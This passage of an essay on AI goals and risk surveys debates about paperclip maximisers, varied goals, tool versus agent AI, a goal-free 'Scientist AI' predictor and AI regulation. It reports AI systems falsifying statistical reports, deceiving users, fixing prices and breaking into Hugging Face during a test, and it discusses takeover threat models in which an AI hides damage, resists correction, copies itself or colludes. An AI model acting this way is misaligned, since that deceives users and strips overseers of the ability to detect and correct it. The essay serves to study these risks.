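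Small changes of setting also mattered a great deal. In two scenarios, models had to do nearly the same work, checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and reporting the result. They falsified the report in 66.7% of runs when it was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. A system with a final goal of meeting targets should have falsified both reports about equally often, unless it estimated that the grant agency was more likely to detect the falsification.

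Li and colleagues also asked each model to judge its own runs. Grok 4.20 recognised 46 of its 49 violations as unethical, and GPT-5.5 recognised 14 of 17, so an inability to see anything wrong doesn't explain most of the violations. The models resemble the maximiser that understands ethics and isn't moved by it, but they also acted honestly in many other runs, so their behaviour looks more like akrasia, the weakness of will that davidad pointed to in humans. However, each model judged its runs afterwards and in a different role, so it may not have made the same judgement while it was working.

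Newer models were not reliably better. Between one version and the next, the rate of violations rose from 40% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. It fell in five other model families, but each of those drops could have been due to chance. AI models did all the judging, and no humans checked their verdicts.

### When nobody asked for a maximum

In both of these tests, somebody had told the model that a number mattered. *BioBlue* (2025) instead gave language models several needs to keep in balance, and found that some models slid into maximising one need. Obedience is a poor explanation for this, because an obedient model should keep balancing. The failure also differs from the random errors that Hägele and colleagues describe, at least if separate runs tend to slide the same way. A system can therefore start with several objectives and end up behaving as if it had one, which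 is the reverse of what davidad expected. Its final goals may not have changed. It may have lost track of the task and fallen back on a habit, since many training tasks reward getting more of something.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. This could be because they cared about the score for its own sake, but the finding fits equally well with agents that wanted to do the job properly and thought the scoring would tell them what the job was.

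## Whether varied goals would make a general system less dangerous

Vaniver restated davidad's argument as the claim that nobody can build a general intelligence without giving it many things to care about. He thought this was fairly good news if it was right. In the 2012 thread under davidad's post, he wrote that general AIs probably wouldn't leave a dead future, though narrow ones might. In his view, a general AI that liked paperclips would found a living civilisation that happened to value them.

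JGWeissman found this hard to believe. He expected a paperclip-making AI that got ahead of its rivals to improve itself until it had nothing to gain from cooperating with humans. It would then become a singleton (an agent so powerful that nothing can oppose it) and cover the universe in paperclips. Vaniver agreed that "humans die in such a scenario" and denied only that the result would count as dead, provided the AI still had drives of its own.

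So they agreed about whether people would survive, but not about whether a future without people would contain anything of value. Some people openly share Vaniver's attitude. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*. He asks whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, given that humans succeeded earlier forms of life. People might instead survive in a small reserve while machines filled the rest of the universe with things of no value.

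An AI's varied interests might make the future livelier, but they would help people survive only if some of them involved people, or if the AI needed people for something else.

### Is a complex future a good one?

In 2012, davidad judged futures mainly by their technology, which he valued for its own sake. He more or less accepted Wei Dai's point that an AI with complex goals probably wouldn't share humans' complex and fragile values, but he didn't mind. He said that people today don't share the values of 50,000 BC and don't regret it, and he doubted that we have the authority to judge a civilisation far more advanced than our own.

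Wei Dai then described an uploaded mind (a person running as software) that takes over the world and halts technology early to keep things stable. davidad agreed that this would be worse than other outcomes, so he was willing to judge some futures after all. Wei Dai asked why technology should count for so much more than happiness or freedom from suffering. davidad answered that progress tends to reduce suffering, and that he thought sophistication and integrated information (roughly, how far a system's parts work as a whole) are less vague than pleasure. Wei Dai replied that the smoothness of the universe is even easier to define, but that nobody thinks we should maximise it.

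Wei Dai had the stronger argument, because a thing can be easy to measure and not worth having. Yet davidad also accepted XiXiDu's summary of davidad's view, which was that we can rate complexity, so we should increase it and the outcome will be good.

A 2023 story by Soares illustrates what this view could lead to. One AI engineer is sure that the AI won't be monomaniacal. Another points out that humans would look monomaniacal to an agent that wanted titanium cubes, since we would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy people and never use one for cubes. The first engineer then hopes that the AI's values will at least be complex. The AI kills everyone and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that are all different but have no one to watch them.

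The story is invented, so it isn't evidence about what AIs will want, but it does show that complex goals can produce a worthless future. davidad could reply that a universe of unfeeling puppets ought to score badly on one of his measures, integrated information, which is what consciousness consists of according to one theory. But then his argument would depend on consciousness, and complexity alone would not be enough.

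Values are complex if no short rule captures them, and fragile if leaving one out spoils the rest. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page for the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so would find the best possible day and repeat it forever.

How bad it is for a future to lack one value depends on how values combine. If ten things each contribute a tenth of what makes a future good, a future that lacks one of them is still 90% as good. If values multiply instead, a future that lacks one of them has no value at all. A future that repeats the same day seems to fall somewhere between. Most people would find it a terrible waste of a universe, but many would still prefer it to extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this outcome is likely, because engineers who could get everything else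 right could probably get novelty right too.

### Why many strange preferences could still end in disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on AIs having a single goal, as the paperclip maximiser does. They expect AIs to have many odd preferences. They suggest, for example, that an AI might come to value some of its instrumental strategies for their own sake, as humans seem to have done. It could end up with preferences a bit like curiosity and a wish to conserve nature.

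Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with these drives might spend vast resources on its own version of curiosity without being conscious, and preserve a version of humanity altered to suit its taste, even though observers might take the drives as a good sign. They compare this to conservationists, many of whom would happily eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children.

*Resources for Chapter 5* gives two main reasons for expecting the worst. Humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. Neither reason depends on the AI having only one goal. If anything, more goals could mean more uses for the land that people live on. A proof that every general intelligence must have a hundred final goals would rule out the paperclip maximiser, but it would not refute this argument.

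### Dividing up the resources

A small calculation shows what would make a difference. Suppose an AI controls everything within reach and cares about two things. It puts a weight of 0.999 on its own project and 0.001 on human welfare. It gives humans a share $x$ of all resources and keeps the rest. If every extra unit of resources is worth as much as the one before, and a unit does as much for humans as for the project, the AI's utility is

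$$U(x) = 0.001\,x + 0.999\,(1-x)$$

A system that puts a weight of 0.001 on human welfare gains 0.001 and loses 0.999 for each unit it gives to humans, so it gives them nothing. It would still give them nothing if the weight were 0.49.

Now suppose the AI values both things on a logarithmic curve:

$$U(x) = 0.001 \ln x + 0.999 \ln(1-x)$$

At the best division, a little more for either side would add equally to the AI's utility, so

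$$\frac{0.001}{x} = \frac{0.999}{1-x}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad x = 0.001$$

If humans got 0.1% of everything, that would be a lot. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so 0.1% of the Sun's output would be roughly two million times what the planet gets now.

| What the agent cares about | Humans' share if every unit is worth the same | Humans' share on a logarithmic curve |
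|---|---|---|
| Its project (0.999) and human welfare (0.001) | 0 | 0.1% |
| A thousand projects, none involving humans | 0 | 0 |
| Human welfare only | 100% | 100% |

The number of goals an agent has matters far less than whether it has some concern for humans and whether its goals have diminishing returns. Having a thousand goals doesn't help if none of them involves humans. The right goal would be enough on its own. If each additional unit of a goal is worth as much as the last, an agent with many goals will put all its resources into whichever has the most weight, so it will behave much like an agent with one.

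The logarithm slightly overstates the humans' share, because it makes leaving them with nothing infinitely bad. Suppose the AI instead values $n$ units at $\ln(1+n)$, which is zero when $n$ is zero. If it has fewer than 998 units to divide, it gives humans none. If it has a million, it gives them 999, which is again almost exactly 0.1%. So the result holds for an AI with a lot to divide.

We don't know which curve an advanced AI would have. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences language models state when questioned often fit a logarithmic curve, but those answers may not predict how a much more powerful system would divide a galaxy.

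The weight of 0.001 also assumes that the AI cares about human welfare as humans understand it. Yudkowsky and Soares think most of the problem lies in this assumption. They argue that an AI could have some humanlike values without having all human values at a low weight. Suppose one of its millions of preferences is for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes are people and build a paradise for them.

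The formula also adds the two values as if they were independent. An AI that liked having humans around might have other preferences about what humans should be like, and would change humans to fit them. It could even satisfy a concern for human welfare by replacing everyone alive with people who are easier to please.

This is a strong argument against expecting a good future from a small amount of concern. It is a weaker argument that AI would cause human extinction, since people are still alive in several of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples. They answer in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that such cases are unlikely, and they think the AI would be far more likely to consume the Earth for its resources.

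### Would an AI care even a little?

Soares discusses the same hope in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Machines now do most of the work horses used to do, but horses are still around because some people like them. An AI would likewise spare humans if it liked having them around more than it liked whatever else it could make from their atoms. But he says that nobody knows how to build such an AI, and that we don't seem to be on track to find out.

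Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful. He thinks it plausible that AIs will be at least somewhat nice to humans, as humans are to animals. In a comment on Soares's post, he argued that keeping people alive would use such a tiny part of the universe's resources that even very weak reasons to do so could be enough.

The numbers in the example support him if the AI has any real concern for humans. Suppose it values every unit of resources for its project equally, and leaving the Earth its sunlight provides a thousandth of all the welfare it could ever give humans. If it puts a weight of 0.001 on human welfare, leaving the sunlight adds a millionth to its utility, while the lost light subtracts about half a billionth, even if the Sun is all it has. The gain is about 2,000 times the loss, so it leaves the sunlight. Humans get nothing only if the weight is zero or extremely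 small, or if the AI cares about something other than their survival.

Christiano also suggested that humans could make a kind of trade. People in a future that went well might simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to be kind. This is very speculative, and it requires someone to survive somewhere to run the simulations. But it could work even on an AI that didn't care about humans, such as a paperclip maximiser, if the reward were paperclips.

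Christiano agreed with part of Soares's worry. He thought an AI might well care about what happens to humans in a way that conflicts with what they want for themselves, but he objected to the idea that it would be indifferent enough to just use them for their atoms.

Yudkowsky later took Soares's side in a post, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence). The debate still seemed unresolved, so someone started a forum thread, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, to move it forward. One person answered that the outcome depends on how the AI went wrong. Companies that cut corners under competitive pressure might produce an AI that cares about human welfare alongside other things. That AI might leave a gap for the Earth in the shell of solar collectors it builds around the Sun. An AI with completely arbitrary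 values would have no reason to leave one.

All of this concerns an AI that has already taken everything and is deciding what to give back. Its motives could also matter earlier, by stopping it from taking control. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, yet can still be reliable enough to use. Perhaps an AI with alien drives could likewise reject chances to seize power reliably enough. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but thinks relying on it with systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

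### Starting from human writing

davidad's reason for hope in 2026 is the order in which language models learn things. In the conversation that Vals and davidad published, he called it extremely important that today's leading models took in all of human literature before they began to optimise for goals. AlphaZero had no such start, and he still thinks it shows how someone could build a cold, amoral optimiser.

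davidad compares good values to the lowest point of a basin, where a ball ends up no matter where inside the basin it starts. He thinks current models are inside the right basin but well above the bottom, and that reflection, including their work training their successors, will probably take them further down. He concedes that the basin is small in the sense that specifying a starting point inside it might take gigabits of information. Nobody could supply that much by writing a reward function for an untrained network, but he thinks human writing already contains it.

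When reflecting on its goals, a model that has learned from a few thousand years of moral argument has more standards to judge them by than a paperclip maximiser, which can judge them only by how many paperclips they would produce. The model could still choose a bad standard, however.

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, davidad suggested how training could make a model's values better or worse. Researchers had found that a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code would also praise Hitler when asked about its favourite politician. davidad concludes that a model's good and bad traits tend to move together. He thinks human writing is slightly good on average, so models start out slightly good. Training them against a wise judge, he says, improves everything from their honesty to their kindness, while training them only to pass tests makes them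 more deceptive. He blames too much training on tests for what he calls the pathological lying of OpenAI's o3.

If he is right, human values may be less fragile than they look. An AI that learned values as a bundle would be unlikely to learn every human value except novelty. But the values in a bundle can also go bad together, as they did in the finding he relies on.

The values davidad expects at the bottom of the basin differ from current human values. He thinks it would be a mistake for recognisably human systems to keep control of most of the reachable universe. He describes the good, roughly, as flourishing that leaves nobody worse off and draws on many different kinds of mind, and he calls optimising for any single measure of the world essentially "the root of all evil". A rule that leaves nobody worse off ought to protect the people alive now, but a commenter on the conversation asked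 whether davidad's theory fits with human flourishing in the near term. davidad doesn't claim that it guarantees survival. He put the risk at 5–8% in January 2026 and later at under 5%. About one percentage point of that was the chance that machines would outcompete humans for land because solar panels would be more profitable than farms.

### Alfour's dissent

Gabriel Alfour, whose projects try to get people to coordinate on slowing AI down, disagreed with nearly all of this in *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a January 2026 dialogue with davidad. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would arrive at independently. davidad argued that leading models had grasped such a concept of the good at some point between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whereas earlier models had only mirrored human values. Alfour thought that no human or machine had found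 one yet. He said that our moral judgements work fairly well close to everyday experience but fail massively outside it.

davidad asked what Alfour would expect to see if morality were natural but hard, like computing integrals. Alfour said there would be a canonical definition of morals and whole classes of moral problems with known solutions. He added that models don't have this knowledge either, since they give contradictory answers depending on how people ask. davidad replied that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. That is a fair point about how long such things can take. It also means that the lack of agreement so far is only weak evidence for either of them.

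Alfour and davidad disagreed less about how models behave. Alfour said that Claude Opus was very deceptive and that he expected terrible results from giving it more power. davidad agreed that models often try to deceive their users. He compared the models to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam, and who will improve with practice. A commenter raised the harder problem that a model may know what "good" means and not care. The comparison with the student doesn't address this, because exams test only knowledge.

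Alfour also thought that most of what people know about goodness lies in how they built their societies rather than in any one person's sense of morality. He thought most people would be terrible if they had enormous power, and he expected the same of Claude. davidad agreed that one all-powerful AI would be bad but didn't expect one, since millions of copies of Claude already exist and none has much advantage over the others. On the podcast, he imagined 20 AIs working together, each with a one in 1,000 chance per day of turning against its users, and said that a majority of them would never do so.

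If the 20 act independently, he is right. The chance that 11 or more of them defect on the same day is about 2 in $10^{28}$. But if they are copies that fail for the same reasons, the chance could be close to one in 1,000, or about once every three years. davidad's remedy is to use different models and give them different standing instructions. On this view, variety among AI systems may improve safety more than varied goals within each one. Alfour wasn't reassured, and expected a society of a million Claudes to go on lying to him.

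### Evidence that davidad can't hand on

davidad said in the dialogue that his confidence had come back over the previous year as a result of talking to language models about the good. Alfour thought this was a reason for distrust. Anyone who spends a thousand hours with something, he argued, comes to share its associations and tastes, however clever they are. davidad conceded that he would have stayed away from the models if his only concern had been to protect his own judgement.

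Some of his judgments also fit poorly with the test results. He considers Claude Opus 4.8 a step in the wrong direction and Fable 5 a return to the right one, but Fable 5 fixed prices more often than Opus 4.8 in Andon Labs' business simulations. He thinks Claude learned to treat tests as games because Anthropic tells it during training that it is in an evaluation and that trying to break the evaluation is good, though he admits he can't prove this.

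The podcast's host had Fable 5 write an introduction to the episode. In it, the model wrote that it agreed with davidad on one point, but that its agreement would be just as likely if models had only learned to mirror what wise-sounding people approve of. The same is true of most of what a model might say to davidad in private.

davidad is frank about this. He said on the podcast that his evidence was so much a matter of personal experience that "I can't even transfer the evidence". He didn't think he had been fooled, but he thought it would be wrong for listeners to change their minds on the strength of his conviction. He suggested that they spend about $50 on long, curious conversations with the models themselves, though anyone who follows this advice takes on the risk that Alfour described. His prediction in the dialogue is easier for other people to check. He expects that by 2032 much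 of the confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will have gone.

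## How harm from narrow optimisers differs from harm from general agents

In the 2012 thread under davidad's post, Vaniver thought narrow AIs were more likely than general ones to leave a dead future. Written out in full, the reassuring argument goes roughly like this:

1. Only an AI with a narrow goal would turn everything into paperclips.
2. An AI with a narrow goal is a narrow AI.
3. A general AI isn't a narrow AI.
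4. So a general AI wouldn't turn everything into paperclips.

Step 1 is roughly right, although an agent with many goals can also put everything into the one with the most weight. Step 3 is true if "narrow AI" means a system with narrow ability, but then step 2 assumes the very thing the two sides dispute. On the face of it, narrow goals and narrow ability can come apart in both directions:

| | One narrow goal | Several goals |
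|---|---|---|
| **Narrow ability** | A chess program that aims only to win | The simulated agent of Dulberg and colleagues, which kept four needs in balance on a small grid |
| **General ability** | The paperclip maximiser (imagined) | A human being |

Nobody has built a paperclip maximiser, but the other three entries exist. Large language models belong in the bottom row and probably in the right-hand column, though it isn't clear which of their many preferences are final goals.

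The argument also reverses which kind of machine is more dangerous. To fill the universe with paperclips, a machine has to build spacecraft and overcome opposition, and a machine with narrow ability can't do either. If two machines both have the single goal of making paperclips, the one with more general ability is more dangerous. Whether a general machine is likely to have such a goal is a separate question.

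### What turns a bad objective into harm

People often give machines bad objectives, usually with little harm. The amount of harm depends largely on what the system can do, what it knows, how far ahead it plans and whether people can correct it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses all four factors.

A system's "affordances" are the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome has almost none, however intelligent they are. A system with access only to the internet still has many, since the head of a large organisation could do the whole job online, and hackers have done a lot of damage that way. Even a system confined to one computer can act through the people who read its answers.

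A system also needs a model of the world to find harmful plans, and a model of people to deceive or persuade them. Müller and Cannon point out that a real chess program has no information about what the pieces look like. It can't threaten its opponent because its model doesn't include an opponent who could be frightened.

The time horizon matters because many harmful plans leave an AI worse off at first and better off later. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest restricting an AI to short-term planning.

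Finally, people can stop most harm once they notice it. Suppose a system with a faulty objective does £1,000 of damage a day. If its operators fix the fault after ten days, the damage totals £10,000, but if the system can hide the damage for a year, it reaches £365,000. A system that foresees the correction and tries to prevent it might also copy itself to other computers, or behave well until it no longer needs its operators.

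| | Chess program | Content recommender | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Range of actions** | Legal moves | Choosing what each user sees next | Anything a person can do online, including hiring people |
| **Model of world and people** | The board | Patterns in what users watch and click | Includes its operators, its hardware and the law |
| **Time horizon** | The end of the game | Depends on what training rewards | Could be years |
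| **Response to correction** | None | None, but its owner may object | Could foresee it, hide from it or resist it |

If someone accidentally told the chess program to lose its queen as quickly as possible, it would play badly but hurt nobody. The same mistake in a general agent that cared about the result could be serious, because the agent might look for ways to guarantee that it always had a queen to lose.

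The recommender is the hardest of the three to judge. Each of its actions is tiny, but it takes very many. Its time horizon can also change when engineers change how they train it. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions that YouTube moved from predicting the next video a user would watch to reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards that follow its choices.

Suppose one video would keep a user watching for 10 minutes tonight and another for only 6, but the second would also bring the user back for 8 minutes tomorrow. A system trained to maximise tonight's viewing would pick the first, while one trained to maximise viewing over both days would pick the second, for a total of 14 minutes. The second video could be the start of a good history course, or a rumour that makes the user anxious enough to check for news. The objective measures only minutes, so it would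 score the two the same. The system can learn to pick the rumour without understanding anxiety, as long as training makes choices that led to more viewing more likely.

### Harm that needs no general ability

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, showed that a small change can make a useful narrow system dangerous. Their software proposed new molecules as possible medicines and normally penalised those it predicted would be toxic. As a test, the researchers rewarded predicted toxicity instead. Within hours, the software had listed thousands of candidates, including some known chemical weapons. It did this without any wish to hurt anyone, any plan or any knowledge of war. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, so the test didn't show that the new ones would work as predicted, and anyone using the list would still need chemists, materials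 and a laboratory.

The evidence on recommenders is more mixed. A speech published by the University of Oxford (2026) puts the human attention they steer at around 14 billion hours a day, or about an hour and three quarters per person. The speaker's small example of preferences drifting is someone who watches cat videos for half an hour without meaning to. But that person may simply like cats, and the number of hours doesn't show how much harm the steering does.

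An experiment around the 2020 American election gives better evidence. Researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users feeds in date order instead of the usual ranking. Over three months these users spent much less time on the two sites, but the researchers found no significant change in how politically polarised they were. The experiment may have missed an effect on polarisation, though, because it was short and the users' friends still had the ordinary feed.

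Some harm arises even when a narrow system does its job perfectly. Gwern gives the example of navigation apps, which can make traffic worse by finding the best route for each driver separately. Suppose 4,000 drivers have to cross a town by one of two routes. Each route consists of a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes 1 minute for every 100 cars on it. If half the drivers take each route, everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Now suppose an app adds a back street to its map that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. The first driver to use it needs only about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so the app recommends it to everyone. All 4,000 cars then use both narrow roads, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 more than before. The app is still giving each driver the fastest route available, because replacing either narrow road with a wide one would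 make that driver's trip 85 minutes.

Even a narrow system that doesn't resist correction can be hard to correct if it is fast enough. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty trading software. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because a high-speed trading firm can't wait for people to check each decision, and they may not understand a fault before the losses mount.

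### Who directs the system

Müller and Cannon expect highly capable instrumental AI to be able to do significant damage "if designed or used badly", and they allow that the risk might even be catastrophic. They don't think this risk depends on superintelligence, and they expect the problem of controlling AI to take "a very different shape" if this is the real threat.

The difference is largely in who chooses the aim and who chooses the steps. Nobody chose the traffic jam, but people deliberately chose a harmful aim in the toxicity test, and a criminal could do the same. Restricting access to such software and checking orders for dangerous chemicals would help. A company that runs a recommender chooses the aim, usually without wanting any harm, and training determines the steps. Regulators could make the company measure the effects and change the aim.

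*AGI isn't just a technology*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes something that kills people by accident or misuse from something that decides to kill them and makes a plan. People die in both cases, but a planner can respond to whatever they do to stop it, which something like a traffic jam cannot do.

With general agents, it is also less clear that a person always sets the aim. *Math for AI safety* (2026) rejects the old idea that software can't have goals and only its operator does. When an agent books the wrong flight, even the operator asks what it was trying to do. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents adopted the aim of breaking into the site after getting it from another AI agent rather than a human. This doesn't show that breaking in was a final goal for any of them, but a rule covering only instructions from people would have missed the instruction to break in.

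### Many specialised services instead of one agent

If general agents are the more serious danger, people could try to get the benefits of general ability without building a general agent. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which many specialised AI services together do everything a superintelligence could. One service might design a bridge, another check the design and a third estimate the cost. Each has a limited task, and no single system needs to have the goal of getting the bridge built.

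Together the services would have general ability, in the sense used in this debate, without needing to share a final goal. Drexler's model is awkward for both sides because it suggests that generality doesn't require a single mind, whether that mind has many concerns, as Vaniver thought, or only one.

An obvious objection is that somebody could connect the services to a program that pursues a goal. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that if people can build general AIs that follow instructions, it is probably trivial to build misaligned agents by the same methods, whether or not the instruction-following AIs were made of tools. The post doesn't count this against research on tools in particular, since almost any approach has the same problem. Drexler doesn't deny the problem. The post quotes him as writing that his intention is "not to disregard agent-focused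 concerns".

The services might also cooperate in ways nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents with sufficiently limited abilities could be safe enough to operate, especially if their actions are limited too, as with a system that only drives a car. But they warn that several narrow agents might collude.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern doubts that tools will stay tools. He quotes an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who used Google Maps as his model of a safe AI. The software works out which route scores best and shows it to the user, who can ignore it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both calculate the best action, after which a tool summarises the result and an agent carries out the action. By this description they differ only in the last step, which a programmer can quickly change.

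Owners of narrow software have good commercial reasons to remove the person who approves its decisions. Suppose a trading decision takes ten seconds, five for the software and five for a person to approve it. Making the software ten times as fast cuts the total only to 5.5 seconds. Removing the person as well cuts it to half a second. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for more of the delay, and the owner gains more by removing them. The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

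Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools at thinking as well as acting. A system that can choose which data to collect, or how long to spend on a problem, learns more than one that has to take whatever it is given. A doctor who can order tests will usually diagnose better than one who only reads the file. Gwern adds that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so do whatever a tool does. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

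*Tools want to become agents*, an older post, makes a related argument about planning. It considers an owner who asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve something with the resources the owner has. The AI is one of those resources, and may be the most powerful, so the best plan may well be to let the AI act.

Critics reply that plenty of software has stayed passive, such as spreadsheets, which still calculate only what users tell them to. They also argue that most of the ability of today's large models comes from predicting fixed collections of data, with action added later. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that agents must be more intelligent, but it does little to show that people won't build them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that companies are trying to make their models act on their own because customers want this. *Superintelligence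 and Law* (2026) considers the prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone had a credible way to make them safe, and concludes that it has not come true. This evidence supports Gwern's economic argument, whether or not he is right that agents are more intelligent.

### A predictor that wants nothing

Bengio and colleagues propose building a powerful AI without goals. They claim that an agent must have a range of actions, intelligence and goal-directedness to be dangerous, where goal-directedness means preferring some states of the world to others. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no preferences, and it would act only by giving answers. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question.

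A chess program has a preference because it favours winning over losing. On this account, a program that learns to label photographs as cats or dogs simply by fitting its examples has no preference, but it does have one if its designers count mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

This proposal doesn't fit in the table of four combinations, because the table assumes that every system has at least one goal. The Scientist AI would know as much as a general agent, but knowledge alone wouldn't make it pursue anything. If it can exist, a system can understand planning, the future and extinction without caring about them, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that such understanding makes a system care.

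Even a system that only makes predictions may have a goal, which is to be right. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail, customers hear about it and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If training then rewarded the system for being right, it could learn to make predictions that come true because it made them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent this by training the system only on a fixed set of data, so that what happens after it gives an answer never affects its training in that run.

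They also want to stop it from picking up human drives by imitating human writing. If someone writes that a medicine works, the data would record it as "this person claimed that it works", and the system would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The system would likewise try to explain a threat or a plea to stay alive rather than copy it.

They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

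$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

- $Q$ is a predictor, and $\nu_t$ gives the chance of each possible predictor after $t$ steps of training.
- A predictor is dangerous if the chance of some specified serious harm would still be above a set limit after a safety check had blocked its riskiest answers.
- $R_{\text{shell}}$ comes from grouping randomly chosen predictors by how far they are from the ideal one. It is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group.
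- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply that share.

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training can make that share at most 1,000 times larger, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would need many wrong answers that fit together. Suppose a harmful plan gets through only if the predictor underestimates the danger in 20 separate checks, with a one in ten chance of doing so in each. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in $10^{20}$. But, as with davidad's 20 AIs, the errors could share a cause, and then the risk would be far higher. Bengio and colleagues answer that even a hidden optimiser inside the predictor would have to produce such a pattern, and that nothing in training rewards this. Their answer is plausible, but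 the proof assumes a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$ rather than establishing one, and someone would have to show that both numbers are small for a system people can build.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what may be the most likely problems: people misusing an honest predictor, harm from its honest mistakes, and agents that people build on top of it. Bengio and colleagues had already described in 2025 how easily someone could build such an agent. A user asks the predictor what an agent with a certain goal would do next, does it, reports the result and asks again. After enough rounds, the user and the predictor together are an agent with whatever goal the user chose. If that goal is to make paperclips, they may be as close to a paperclip maximiser as anyone could get. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the predictor to block dangerous questions and answers, but they say technical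 measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes writing this distinction into law. He describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants to prevent systems from having all three at or above the level of top human experts. A self-driving car lacks generality, for example, and a general, highly intelligent system that only answers questions lacks autonomy. He calls AI that stays under human control "Tool AI".

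Aguirre's main legal instrument is liability. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems cause, even if nobody could prove carelessness, and each company involved could be liable for the whole amount. Developers could avoid this by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build the dangerous combination. He would also limit how fast models run and how much computation is used to train them. The initial training limit would be $10^{27}$ operations per model, more than anyone had used by March 2025.

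Aguirre himself raises two of the best objections. The first is that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, so it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. This is close to Gwern's point, and it means a regulator would have to judge what a system could become as well as what it is. The second is that an expert system for virology should, he thinks, probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. The 2022 toxicity test supports him, since it used a narrow and passive system.

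A system's goals do not directly affect its classification. A paperclip maximiser would fall in the forbidden area because of what it could do, and so would an equally able AI that loved humanity. A regulator can test abilities far more easily than final goals, which helps justify an approach that may seem crude.

### What European law looks at

The European Union's AI Act already gives generality a legal role. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model's abilities are great enough to create "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model is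 in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

These tests measure what a model can do, using computation as a rough proxy for ability. They don't measure how many final goals the model has or what those goals are. Goals play only a minor part in the Act. Its definition of an AI system mentions "explicit or implicit objectives", and its introductory text lists problems of control and "alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. A provider looking for systemic risks might therefore have to examine whether its model pursues aims nobody gave it.

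The Act regulates narrow systems mostly by how people use them, with stricter duties in areas such as hiring and medical devices. It also bans certain manipulative techniques that seriously harm people by distorting their behaviour, whether the distortion is the objective or only the effect. The ban can therefore apply to a recommender without proof that distortion was its objective.

Aguirre thinks the Act will reduce some risks but do little about the largest. Enforcement against American companies is weak, he writes, and military AI is exempt. The Act doesn't treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk or prevent anyone from developing it. It also leaves a gap for narrow systems, because a molecule generator like the one from 2022 would not count as a general-purpose model, however dangerous its output.
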